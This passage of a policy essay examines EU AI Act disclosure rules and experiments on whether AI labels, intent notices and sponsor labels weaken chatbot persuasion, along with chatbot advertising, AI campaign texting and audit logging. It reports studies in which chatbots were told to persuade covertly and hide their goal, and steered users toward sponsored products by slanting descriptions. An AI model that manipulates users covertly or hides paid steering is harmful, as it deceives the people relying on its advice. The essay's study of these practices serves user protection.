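Point 38 lists methods that are "not necessary and, when used alone, insufficient" for telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The list includes notices buried in terms and conditions, as well as metadata and watermarks that users can't perceive at the point of interaction. The Commission adds that these marks remain suitable for the separate duty to make content detectable. It thus accepts that a hidden mark doesn't inform the person in the conversation, though this doesn't imply that marks are useless to someone who examines the text later.

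Point 88 concerns the duty to mark content, and says that providers may be exempt for some content that an AI generates in real time. Several conditions must all hold:

- People consume the content immediately, and nobody records, stores or passes it on.
- Marking it is not technically feasible.
- The people exposed to it know that it is AI-generated or manipulated.

The better reading is that text can qualify for the exception in principle, for instance when a game character's lines appear on screen and then vanish. The examples given are video games and virtual reality, but the wording doesn't limit the exception to sound, pictures and immersive sessions. Point 62, on virtual replicas of people and objects, refers to the exception in a sentence that covers text as well as audio, images and video.

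Ordinary chatbot text would almost never meet the conditions for the exception. Most chat services save conversations for users to return to, and users can copy any reply and send it to someone else. A provider would also struggle to argue that marking is infeasible when Anthropic already marks Claude's text everywhere. The strongest argument for infeasibility concerns very short replies, which the Code exempts anyway. A spoken conversation that nobody records comes closer to meeting the conditions, but its provider would still have to show that the audio could not carry a mark. Keeping transcripts of its chats, as a regulator might want, would be enough to disqualify the pension company from the exception.

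Where the exception applies because live content is too hard to mark, the provider still has to tell people that the content comes from an AI, for example with a notice at the start of the session. The Commission's fallback protects people only if knowing that they are talking to an AI changes how they respond to it.

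## Does knowing that it is an AI weaken its influence?

In most experiments so far, telling people that an AI is addressing them has done little to weaken its influence. But most of those experiments tested AI that argued with factual claims, which are just as true or false whoever presents them.

### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested messages that readers could not reply to. They had 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

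The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by about 0.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about 2 points. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the AI-label group, 94.6% of people believed the label, as did 89.3% of the human-label group. The AI label was also new information to many people, since only 31% of the unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had. The label's failure to weaken the message's influence therefore can't be explained only by people already knowing that an AI wrote it.

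However, Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views, presented the supposed AI and human authors as equally expert, and used evidence-based messages with the factual errors corrected. They expect labels to matter more when an AI imitates personal, human appeals. Even in this study, older participants reacted about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

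### From text to conversation

People might care more about who is speaking when they can reply. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", which let them assume it was a human. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

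Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between labels or styles. A statistical comparison favoured a model that left out both label and style by more than 500,000 to 1. That model dropped six terms at once, which makes the ratio less decisive than it sounds. If the evidence were spread evenly, each term would account for a factor of about 9.

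The bigger weakness is that the word "expert" did not convince everyone that their partner was human. In their closing comments, 45% of the people who were told they were talking to an expert clearly took it for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. This would have weakened any effect of believing the partner was human. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI did not change the result, but their suspicions may have depended on how the conversation went.

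### Three notices for one chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared disclosing that a chatbot is an AI with disclosing its intent, using live chats in late July 2026, a week before the EU's requirement to disclose AI took effect. Each of their 1,500 British participants rated one of 60 policy proposals on a 0–100 scale, then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its goal secret. It was the same for everyone, and its server never received information about which notice a participant had seen.

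One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The third saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. This card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

| Outcome | No notice | AI-identity notice | AI-identity notice plus instructions |
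|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| People who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Awareness of a persuasion attempt (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63 | 64 | 59 |

(The last two rows are estimates for someone who began at the midpoint of the attitude scale.)

The AI-identity notice made practically no difference. The half-point gap between the first two groups shrinks to 0.06 points after adjusting for people's starting attitudes and the policy they discussed.

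Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they set bounds of ±3.7 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They then rejected both the hypothesis that the notice reduced persuasion by at least 3.7 points and the hypothesis that it increased persuasion by at least that much. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, lay within the bounds.

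The bounds were fairly wide, because 3.7 points is 29% of the chatbot's effect without a notice. A notice that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence could have passed the test. But the interval is narrower than the bounds and extends only to a reduction of about 2 points, or 16%.

The notice probably made little difference because it told people nothing new, as 98–99% of every group knew they were dealing with an AI anyway. Its design is harder to blame, since 97.8% of those who saw the notice remembered it afterwards.

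Adding the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI-identity notice alone (95% confidence interval: 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

### Why the instructions mattered

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with the persuasion knowledge model, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. On this view, people learn how advertisers and salespeople operate, and they use this knowledge to judge a message more critically when they recognise that it is meant to persuade them. For example, a customer who learns that a shop assistant earns commission may wonder why the assistant keeps praising one television. Learning that an AI is speaking doesn't necessarily prompt such thoughts. And telling people that a message is meant to persuade them should add little when that is already obvious.

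The other results fit this explanation. People who saw the instructions were more aware of the persuasion attempt, argued back more, and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. But participants reported their awareness and arguing back after giving their final attitude rating, so the results can't establish that these caused the smaller shift.

An American experiment found a similar pattern with a different warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 people talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The stronger of two such warnings reduced the change in belief by 28%, and people who saw it wrote and argued more.

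That result also shows a drawback of warnings, because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34% of those who received no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who received one. Warnings that make people more resistant to persuasion can reduce the influence of sound arguments as well as unsound ones.

Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them doesn't always visibly reduce its influence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told 132 believers in conspiracy theories that an AI would try to change their minds. Their confidence in the theories fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among people who got no warning, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points, so it could have missed a warning that halved the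 chatbot's effect. The persuasion knowledge model also predicts that a warning would have little effect here, because someone who has just explained why they think the moon landings were faked will quickly notice that the chatbot disagrees.

### Limits of the three-notice experiment

The fullest notice disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The instruction to conceal may have alarmed people more than the goal did. If a company let its chatbot be open about its purpose, its notice would have no such instruction to disclose and might have less effect. The amount of detail may also matter. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people found a full explanation afterwards more informative than the "Sponsored" labels they had seen while choosing.

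Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose policies on which earlier chatbots had moved people by 10 to 21 points. The notice reduced persuasion by about 6 points in the half of these policies on which people were less persuadable and 8 in the other half, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual policies. But on a subject where a chatbot moves people by only 2 points, halving its effect would reduce it by just 1 point.

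People may also stop reading a notice they see every day. Each participant saw the notice before a single conversation, on a card they couldn't skip for ten seconds, and about a fifth still failed to recall the part about intent. A saver opening a pension chatbot for the fifth time would probably pay less attention.

Participants also could not decline the conversation at the start, and had to complete two rounds before leaving. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window as soon as they read that a chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The experiment can't measure how many people would leave, so it may understate how much disclosing the chatbot's intent would protect them.

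### Disclosing hidden sensors

A disclosure can change how people rate a chatbot without clearly changing how much it shifts their opinions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets and each hold four spoken conversations with a chatbot that opposed their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

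Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Afterwards, ratings dropped overall and the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. But across the whole session, participants' attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements, and the researchers found no evidence that the disclosure changed this.

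The design can't show that the disclosure caused the lower ratings. Nobody can forget that they are being measured, so the disclosed conversations always came last. By then, participants had already had two debates and may have grown tired of being contradicted. They also discussed a different topic each time. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect on attitudes. Wei and colleagues say that separating these explanations would require telling some participants from the start and others not at all.

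All the participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so this experiment tested the effect of disclosing a method, not of telling people that they are talking to an AI.

### Studies in which AI labels mattered

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes a penalty for AI labels as a common finding. In one experiment it cites, people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one, especially if the supposed human was an expert. But people may still be influenced by an argument they judge unpersuasive, as the headset study suggests. The survey's example of legal advice is harder to dismiss. People were more willing to act on an AI's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but this preference disappeared when they did.

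In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels also reduced belief in claims implied by AI-generated images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph of a flood is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, but readers can assess the reasons in an argument about college athletes without knowing who wrote it.

The most relevant exception comes from a study of live conversations, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people who had negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. One group knew they were talking to an AI. Another group believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and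 the researchers supported this story with artificial delays, occasional spelling mistakes and office hours. Claude had the same prompts for both groups, including one that made its replies sound human.

Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human label. Ballot and colleagues had predicted a larger drop with the AI label because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

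This result may be inflated. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, leaving about 180 in that group, but applied no equivalent filter to the AI group. The people who remained may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the 13 points to about 9. The blunt, human-like style might also have seemed odd coming from a declared AI.

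### When people think the speaker is human

The effect of a notice that identifies a chatbot as an AI should be measured against what people would otherwise believe. Users of an openly declared chatbot would know that it was an AI anyway, so the comparison is with no notice, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found almost no effect. If a bot poses as a fellow saver, the comparison is with people who wrongly believe they are talking to a human. The evidence on that is thinner and more mixed. Boissin and colleagues found no clear difference, while Ballot and colleagues found a large one.

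The mistaken belief that one is dealing with a human is fairly common. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes experiments with more than 1,300 Americans, which found that most people don't consider that an AI could have written a personal message such as an apology. Careful questioning doesn't reliably expose an AI either. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports on a study in which judges questioned a hidden human and a hidden AI and tried to tell them apart. In such settings, a notice would give people new information.

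To find out whether knowing that a speaker is an AI protects people, researchers could run an experiment with four groups in an online discussion where participants expect to meet other humans. Two groups would get a chatbot that argues only from facts they can check. The other two would get one that makes the same case through invented personal experience, such as "I moved my pension last year and I've never looked back". Within each pair, one group would see a notice before the first message saying that the speaker is an AI, and the other would see none. The analysis should include everyone, even people who suspect an AI and people who leave early.

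The study would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the notice reduced the stories' influence by 3 points more than the facts' influence, assuming attitudes varied as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Researchers would also have to debrief everyone and recruit people who had agreed in advance to possible deception, as Ballot and colleagues did.

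The notice should weaken the invented experience more, because an AI has no pension to move. If it did not, people would be giving weight to testimony they knew was false, and telling them that they are talking to an AI would offer little protection even against a bot that poses as human.

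## Would naming the sponsor protect users?

Users of a declared chatbot already know that it is an AI, but they seldom know who profits from its advice, so naming the sponsor would tell them something new. How much they could do with that information depends on where the paid content appears.

On a search page, an advertiser buys a slot and supplies its text, and the search company labels it "Sponsored", so a wary reader can skip it. When a company pays for a recommendation inside a chatbot's answer, the same model answers the question, selects the products and frames each of them. If Ruth asks a general-purpose assistant to compare four pension funds, and the manager of one has paid for promotion, the model can praise that fund, give the other three a dull sentence each, and ask Ruth about market crashes because the paying fund came through the last one well. The service could label the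 promoted fund's name, but that label wouldn't show Ruth that the payment had also affected the descriptions of the other three.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats an agent's choice of questions as a way for a sponsor to influence users. Its tests are simulations without human shoppers, but the idea fits the pension company's chatbot, which began by asking Ruth what worried her most.

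### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested paid recommendations in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In January and February 2026, they had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Their software randomly designated a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page, and the other four groups talked with a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2.

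| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
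| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

(Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.)

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. People did not choose sponsored books detectably more often when a chat listed them first than when a search page did, so the conversational format mattered little by itself. Instructing the models to persuade led people to choose sponsored books more often, and the effect was about the same for all five models.

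The labelled group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" beside those products. They chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the unlabelled group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment does not rule out that the label helped, because the 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the ten comparisons the researchers made, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February, so differences between the recruits could also have affected the result.

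Covert steering was less effective because the models promoted sponsored books less heavily. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one when openly allowed to persuade, but only 29 more when told to be subtle. With that instruction, they still got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of this group reported noticing any bias.

Salvi and colleagues also found that nearly all the models praised the sponsored books. But users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics. Still, it suggests why a label might miss much of the influence: the label was on the sponsored book, and some of the persuasion happened in the descriptions of the other books.

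### Whether the steering cost buyers anything

After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, reasoning that people who felt pushed into a choice would have taken the money.

This is weak evidence that steering is harmless. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest, but a real sponsor may pay to promote a product because it is more expensive or harder to sell on its merits. The dollar test is also crude. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and the test can't detect a loss to someone who would have taken a dollar over any of the books. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial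 Influence Channel* accordingly concludes only that this one measure did not decline significantly. Ruth stands to lose about £7,800, far more than the price of a book.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book barely changed in the search group but fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Fewer than two in five had kept their book the first time, so the number who kept it fell by roughly a seventh.

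The labelled group changed their minds as often as the others, although they had seen labels all along. The debriefing seems to have told them something the labels had not. But it also presented the study as one about AI manipulation, and some people may have given up their book out of annoyance.

### Why a warning worked better in politics

These results are hard to reconcile with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its political influence. Some of the difference may be statistical noise. Compared with neutral descriptions, the instruction to persuade raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. The label reduced that effect by 5.7 points, or 17%, and the confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 44%. In the political experiment the reduction was 52%, with an interval from about 34% to 71%. These percentages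 treat the baselines as exact. A true reduction of around 40% in both experiments is therefore possible, though the best estimates are far apart.

The notices also differed. In the political experiment, people read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" above the chatbot's instructions. The book buyers learned which products the chatbot would promote. Salvi and colleagues suggest that buyers took the label as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. Nobody has tested this. Showing the chatbot's instructions to another group of book buyers would be a straightforward test.

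Neither notice named a sponsor. The book sponsors didn't exist, and the political chatbot represented an unnamed "campaign promoting this policy" in every group. The two experiments tested disclosing a promotion and disclosing instructions, so the effect of adding a sponsor's name is still unknown.

The stakes may also matter, since the book buyers were spending nothing and had little reason to resist a recommendation that sounded good. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for a product recommended by an AI, relative to one recommended by a human. A commercial disclosure plausibly has more effect when people are spending their own money, but no experiment has compared the same notice at low and high stakes.

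Even suspicious book buyers had little besides the chatbot's own descriptions to judge by, because the researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone arguing about a policy can at least draw on what they already know. This explanation is also untested, but if it is right, a sponsor disclosure would work better when users have another source to consult.

Finally, the two experiments measured different things. Suppose someone rates the sponsored book at 80 out of 100 and the next best at 60, and a warning lowers the first rating to 70. An attitude scale would record a 10-point drop, but the person would still choose the sponsored book. Other work also finds larger effects on what people think than on what they do, or intend to do:

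- In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that exposed an agent's manipulative tactics lowered ratings of its ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered people's intention to rely on its advice by only 0.52.
- *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, draws a similar conclusion from a trial with 400 people solving logic and estimation problems, in which warnings changed awareness more readily than behaviour.

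The book experiment fits this pattern, because the label roughly doubled detection accuracy but barely changed people's choices. But neither of those studies compared a political attitude with a purchase, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

### Advertising in chatbots at the end of 2026

The big chatbot companies say they put advertisements beside answers, not inside them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertisements are labelled, are visually separate from the answer and do not influence it. They appear only on the Free and Go plans, and are not shown to users who say they are under 18 or who OpenAI predicts are under 18. OpenAI also keeps them away from "sensitive or regulated topics", giving health, mental health and politics as examples. Personal finance is not one of the examples but could fall under the same rule.

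OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly since the company began testing advertisements in the United States in February. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

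An advertisement beside the answer can still depend on the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that infers what the user wants over several turns, runs auctions and serves the winning placements. If Ruth mentioned crashes, such a system could pick an advertisement for a cautious fund. But the advertisement would have a label and a border, and she could ignore it.

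Google's and Microsoft's practices are broadly similar. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Microsoft separates advertisements from Copilot's own response, while Google places them above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. As of May, according to the paper, there was no known, publicly documented live service with an open auction for space in the generated text itself. Undocumented private arrangements could exist.

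In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a broader survey for the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) counts seven of nine companies, including Meta, Amazon, Snap and xAI, as confirmed or likely to put advertising in AI chats, use chats to target advertising elsewhere, or both. The count mixes confirmed and suspected cases, and provides little evidence about whether anyone pays for the content of an answer.

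Users can't confirm from their own chats that advertisers have no influence on the answers, but an auditor might be able to partly test this. OpenAI lets people on the Free plan opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer messages. An auditor could ask the same shopping questions many times from free accounts with and without advertisements, and see whether advertisers' products come up more often in the accounts with them. This would miss any influence that affected both groups equally.

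*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which an operator gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. A company like Ruth's pension provider writes the instructions for its own chatbot, so it doesn't need to pay for promotion in the answers. This kind of in-answer promotion is probably more common than the auctions that worry researchers, and the big companies' advertising policies don't mention it.

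### AI texting in the midterms

Political campaigns used the same approach in the 2026 midterms. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes companies that train chatbots to text voters in a candidate's style and record what each voter cares about. One company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that many by July. Another, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

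A partner at Vector Political told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. For every 100,000 people texted, that would be 500 to 2,000 long conversations. These are a seller's figures, and the reply rate is well above the 1.7% that Tadepalli found for one campaign.

By late October, a growing number of campaigns were trying this, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who is "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard. Some of the chatbots only gathered opinions, while others tried to change them.

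Vendors told Javaid that campaigns prefer to stay quiet about this, partly because nobody knows how the public will react. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who was getting up to five political texts a day, complained that she could not tell who had sent them. Even with an AI that gave good information, Party said, "I really have no idea who's on the other side". A notice that the sender is an AI would not resolve her complaint, because it would not identify the sponsor.

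### What current rules reveal

Regulation 2024/900, the EU law on political advertising that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want to build on, comes closest to requiring proper sponsor disclosure, though it doesn't cover chatbots. Extending it to a campaign's own texting bot would be fairly easy, since the bot has one sponsor and one purpose throughout. The campaign would have to name that sponsor, and if it had picked Ruth because its data showed she was close to retirement, it would have to tell her so. A general assistant would be harder to cover, because the Regulation relies on identifying a distinct advertisement.

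Point 31 of the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act covers AI agents that book, buy, negotiate or handle correspondence. Under this point, developers should design them to reveal both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, so that people can see who authorised the agent and who is accountable for the result.

Point 31 would help someone on the other side of a deal. If Ruth sent an agent to negotiate with a fund manager, the manager would learn that it represented Ruth. But Ruth needs to know whether the agent earns a commission from the fund it chooses, and point 31 does not clearly require it to tell her. One could argue that it does, because an agent taking the fund's money acts partly on the fund's behalf. A company could answer that Article 50(1) itself only requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, and that the guidelines, which don't bind the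 courts, can't add a second duty.

The United States has separate rules for advertising and elections. According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), US regulation requires chatbot companies to mark explicitly where they insert advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements dates from 2015, well before companies could pay to have a chatbot describe a competitor less favorably. Marking where an advertisement starts works for a sponsored paragraph, but it is much less clear how a company would comply if the payment affected a whole product comparison.

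North Dakota and California require the first message from a campaign to tell recipients if they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to Javaid, and New Jersey was considering a rule for election information. The timing could be a problem because a human usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies. The notice needs to come with the AI's first message. Deseret News (2026) reports that Utah requires advertisements to disclose AI and that there is no federal policy. All these state rules are about the use of AI, so a campaign could follow them without showing voters the bot's instructions.

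### A disclosure people could use

Forbidding paid persuasion inside answers would be a simpler remedy than disclosure, and the book experiment supports it. Replacing the persuasive chatbot with one that described every book neutrally cut the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points, six times as much as the label did. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives. For general-purpose assistants, such a rule would mostly turn the big companies' stated policy into law.

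It can't cover everything, because a company will always want its own sales chatbot to sell, and a campaign will want its chatbot to campaign. Those need a disclosure. For Ruth's pension company, it might read:

> We own the Harbour fund and earn more if you move to it. This assistant has instructions to recommend Harbour. It has not checked whether Harbour suits you better than your current fund.

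The first sentence of the notice covers the sponsor. Ruth would learn nothing from the company's name alone, since she is on its website, so the notice also has to include what the company stands to gain. If an outside business is paying, the notice should name that business, not the agency that placed the order. A campaign text should name whoever is funding the chatbot, who may not be the candidate it imitates.

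The second sentence summarizes the instructions. A summary is easier to read, but a company can make it as bland as it likes, so users should be able to open the exact wording with one tap. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the wording itself, and nobody knows whether a one-sentence summary would work as well. The third sentence is there because of how the models treated unsponsored books. It warns Ruth that the whole comparison may be lopsided, which a label on Harbour alone would not do.

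The company's software should display the notice outside the chatbot's replies. In the labelled version of the book experiment, models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, and a chatbot that writes its own disclosure could easily do the same.

Ruth should see the notice before the first recommendation, so she can treat what follows with caution, and again before she authorises a transfer. Companies should show it only in conversations that involve a sponsor or sales instruction, so that users who see it know one is involved.

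Users also need a way to act on the information. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a request of about thirty tokens for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in the twelve models it tested. The request may have worked because a table has the same columns for every product, which makes it harder to describe one at length and skimp on the rest. A company could put a button for such a table next to the notice. Ruth's table would show Harbour's charges and ten-year returns beside those of her current fund. An operator could instruct its chatbot to resist these requests or slant its answers, so the button would need checking as well.

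Someone outside the company has to verify all this. The company could file each version of the notice with a regulator, along with the chatbot's instructions and the terms of any payment. An auditor would then compare the filing with the live system and any transcripts of its conversations.

Disclosure would also hurt honest sponsors. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, even though the chatbot argued from facts and evidence. A health ministry that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might get the same reaction. Notices should therefore be worded neutrally, but this risk hardly justifies letting the ministry hide its role.

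### Sponsors who lie, hide or don't exist

A company can lie in a disclosure, but lying about money is harder than lying about purpose. People can argue about whether a chatbot is "helping" or "selling", but whether Harbour's manager paid £150 for a referral is a matter of fact, and the payment should appear in both businesses' accounts. Benefits that involve no payment, such as a share in the fund or access to customers' data, are easier to hide, so the duty should cover them explicitly and carry penalties for leaving them out.

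Sponsor disclosure won't protect users from foreign propagandists and fraudsters, who will ignore the rule. The AI Act's duties formally apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, but that will not deter someone running a scam from an unknown address. The rule could help such people a little if users come to assume that a chatbot without a notice has no sponsor.

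By contrast, an operator within reach of the law that broke the rule would have to keep its steering subtle enough to escape notice, and might gain much less from it. When the models in the experiment were told to persuade covertly, they lost about 60% of the influence that open persuasion had added over neutral descriptions. But those models are almost a year old, and newer ones may be better at being subtle and persuasive together.

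Sponsor disclosure is hardest to apply when the developer has a slant of its own. If an assistant recommends its developer's subscription or shopping service, disclosure still works, provided the law counts the developer as a sponsor whenever it benefits. But a political slant may come from the training data or from the people who rated the model's answers, without any payment or instruction that could be disclosed, and even the developer may not know about it.

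A model's leanings are also hard to trace to a cause. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* makes this point about a bias in the user's favour. It says that evidence of buyers' distrust of commercial motives gives a general-purpose adviser a reason to avoid acting like a commissioned seller, but doesn't prove that training policies made the model cautious. The same is true of a model that is kinder to one party than another. A notice about such a model would have no sponsor to name, and users might take the absence of a name as a sign of neutrality. Outsiders would have to find the slant by asking the model matched questions and comparing its answers.

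## Would keeping conversation logs protect users?

A company that wants to hide its sponsor won't name it in a notice, but records of its chatbot's conversations may still reveal the arrangement. "Logging" can refer to two kinds of record. Provenance logging stores an AI's outputs so that someone can later check whether a text came from it. Audit logging stores the whole exchange, along with the system's instructions, the model version and the list of sponsors, so that someone can examine how the AI influenced the user. Provenance logging would only confirm that the pension company's chatbot wrote its half of the conversation, which Ruth already knew.

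### Matching a text to its source

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposed provenance logging to catch AI text that someone has reworded. The provider stores every output in a form that software can search by similarity. When someone submits a text, the software finds the closest stored output and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. An exact copy scores 1 and a paraphrase usually scores less, so lowering the threshold catches more paraphrases, but it also flags more human writing that happens to resemble a stored output. Human chat messages like "I moved mine last year, best thing I ever did" would often be flagged this way.

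Checking a text against stored conversation logs may still work after a rewrite that would destroy a watermark, because the software can match meaning as well as wording. But *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the method's accuracy by 75%, and notes that only the model's owner can run such a check.

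In the EU's Code of Practice, Bontcheva and colleagues make provenance logging an optional supplement to the other marks and suggest it mainly for text. According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft required logging "where necessary". Signatories that use it may log only outputs, must delete them once they have served their purpose, and must give deployers control over what the system logs.

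These are sensible privacy rules for matching texts, but they would make the log nearly useless for an audit. Without the user's messages, an auditor can't tell what the chatbot was responding to. A company that licensed its sales chatbot from someone else could also use its control over the log to keep very little. Bontcheva and colleagues add that this measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts or user interactions.

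### Auditing Ruth's conversation

Suppose the law required the pension company to keep audit logs. An audit could work like this (the details are invented):

1. The company records every message, the full system prompt, the model version, and any payment or commission connected with the funds the chatbot discusses.
2. Each night, it sends a hash of the day's records to an outside custodian, so that any later edit would show.
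3. An auditor receives a random sample of conversations without names or account numbers. Company staff can open a conversation only for a stated reason, and the system notes who opened it.
4. The auditor starts a full review if savers complain, if the sampled conversations look one-sided, or if savers choose the Harbour fund suspiciously often.
5. If the review finds improper steering, the regulator orders the company to change the prompt, tell the affected savers and compensate them.

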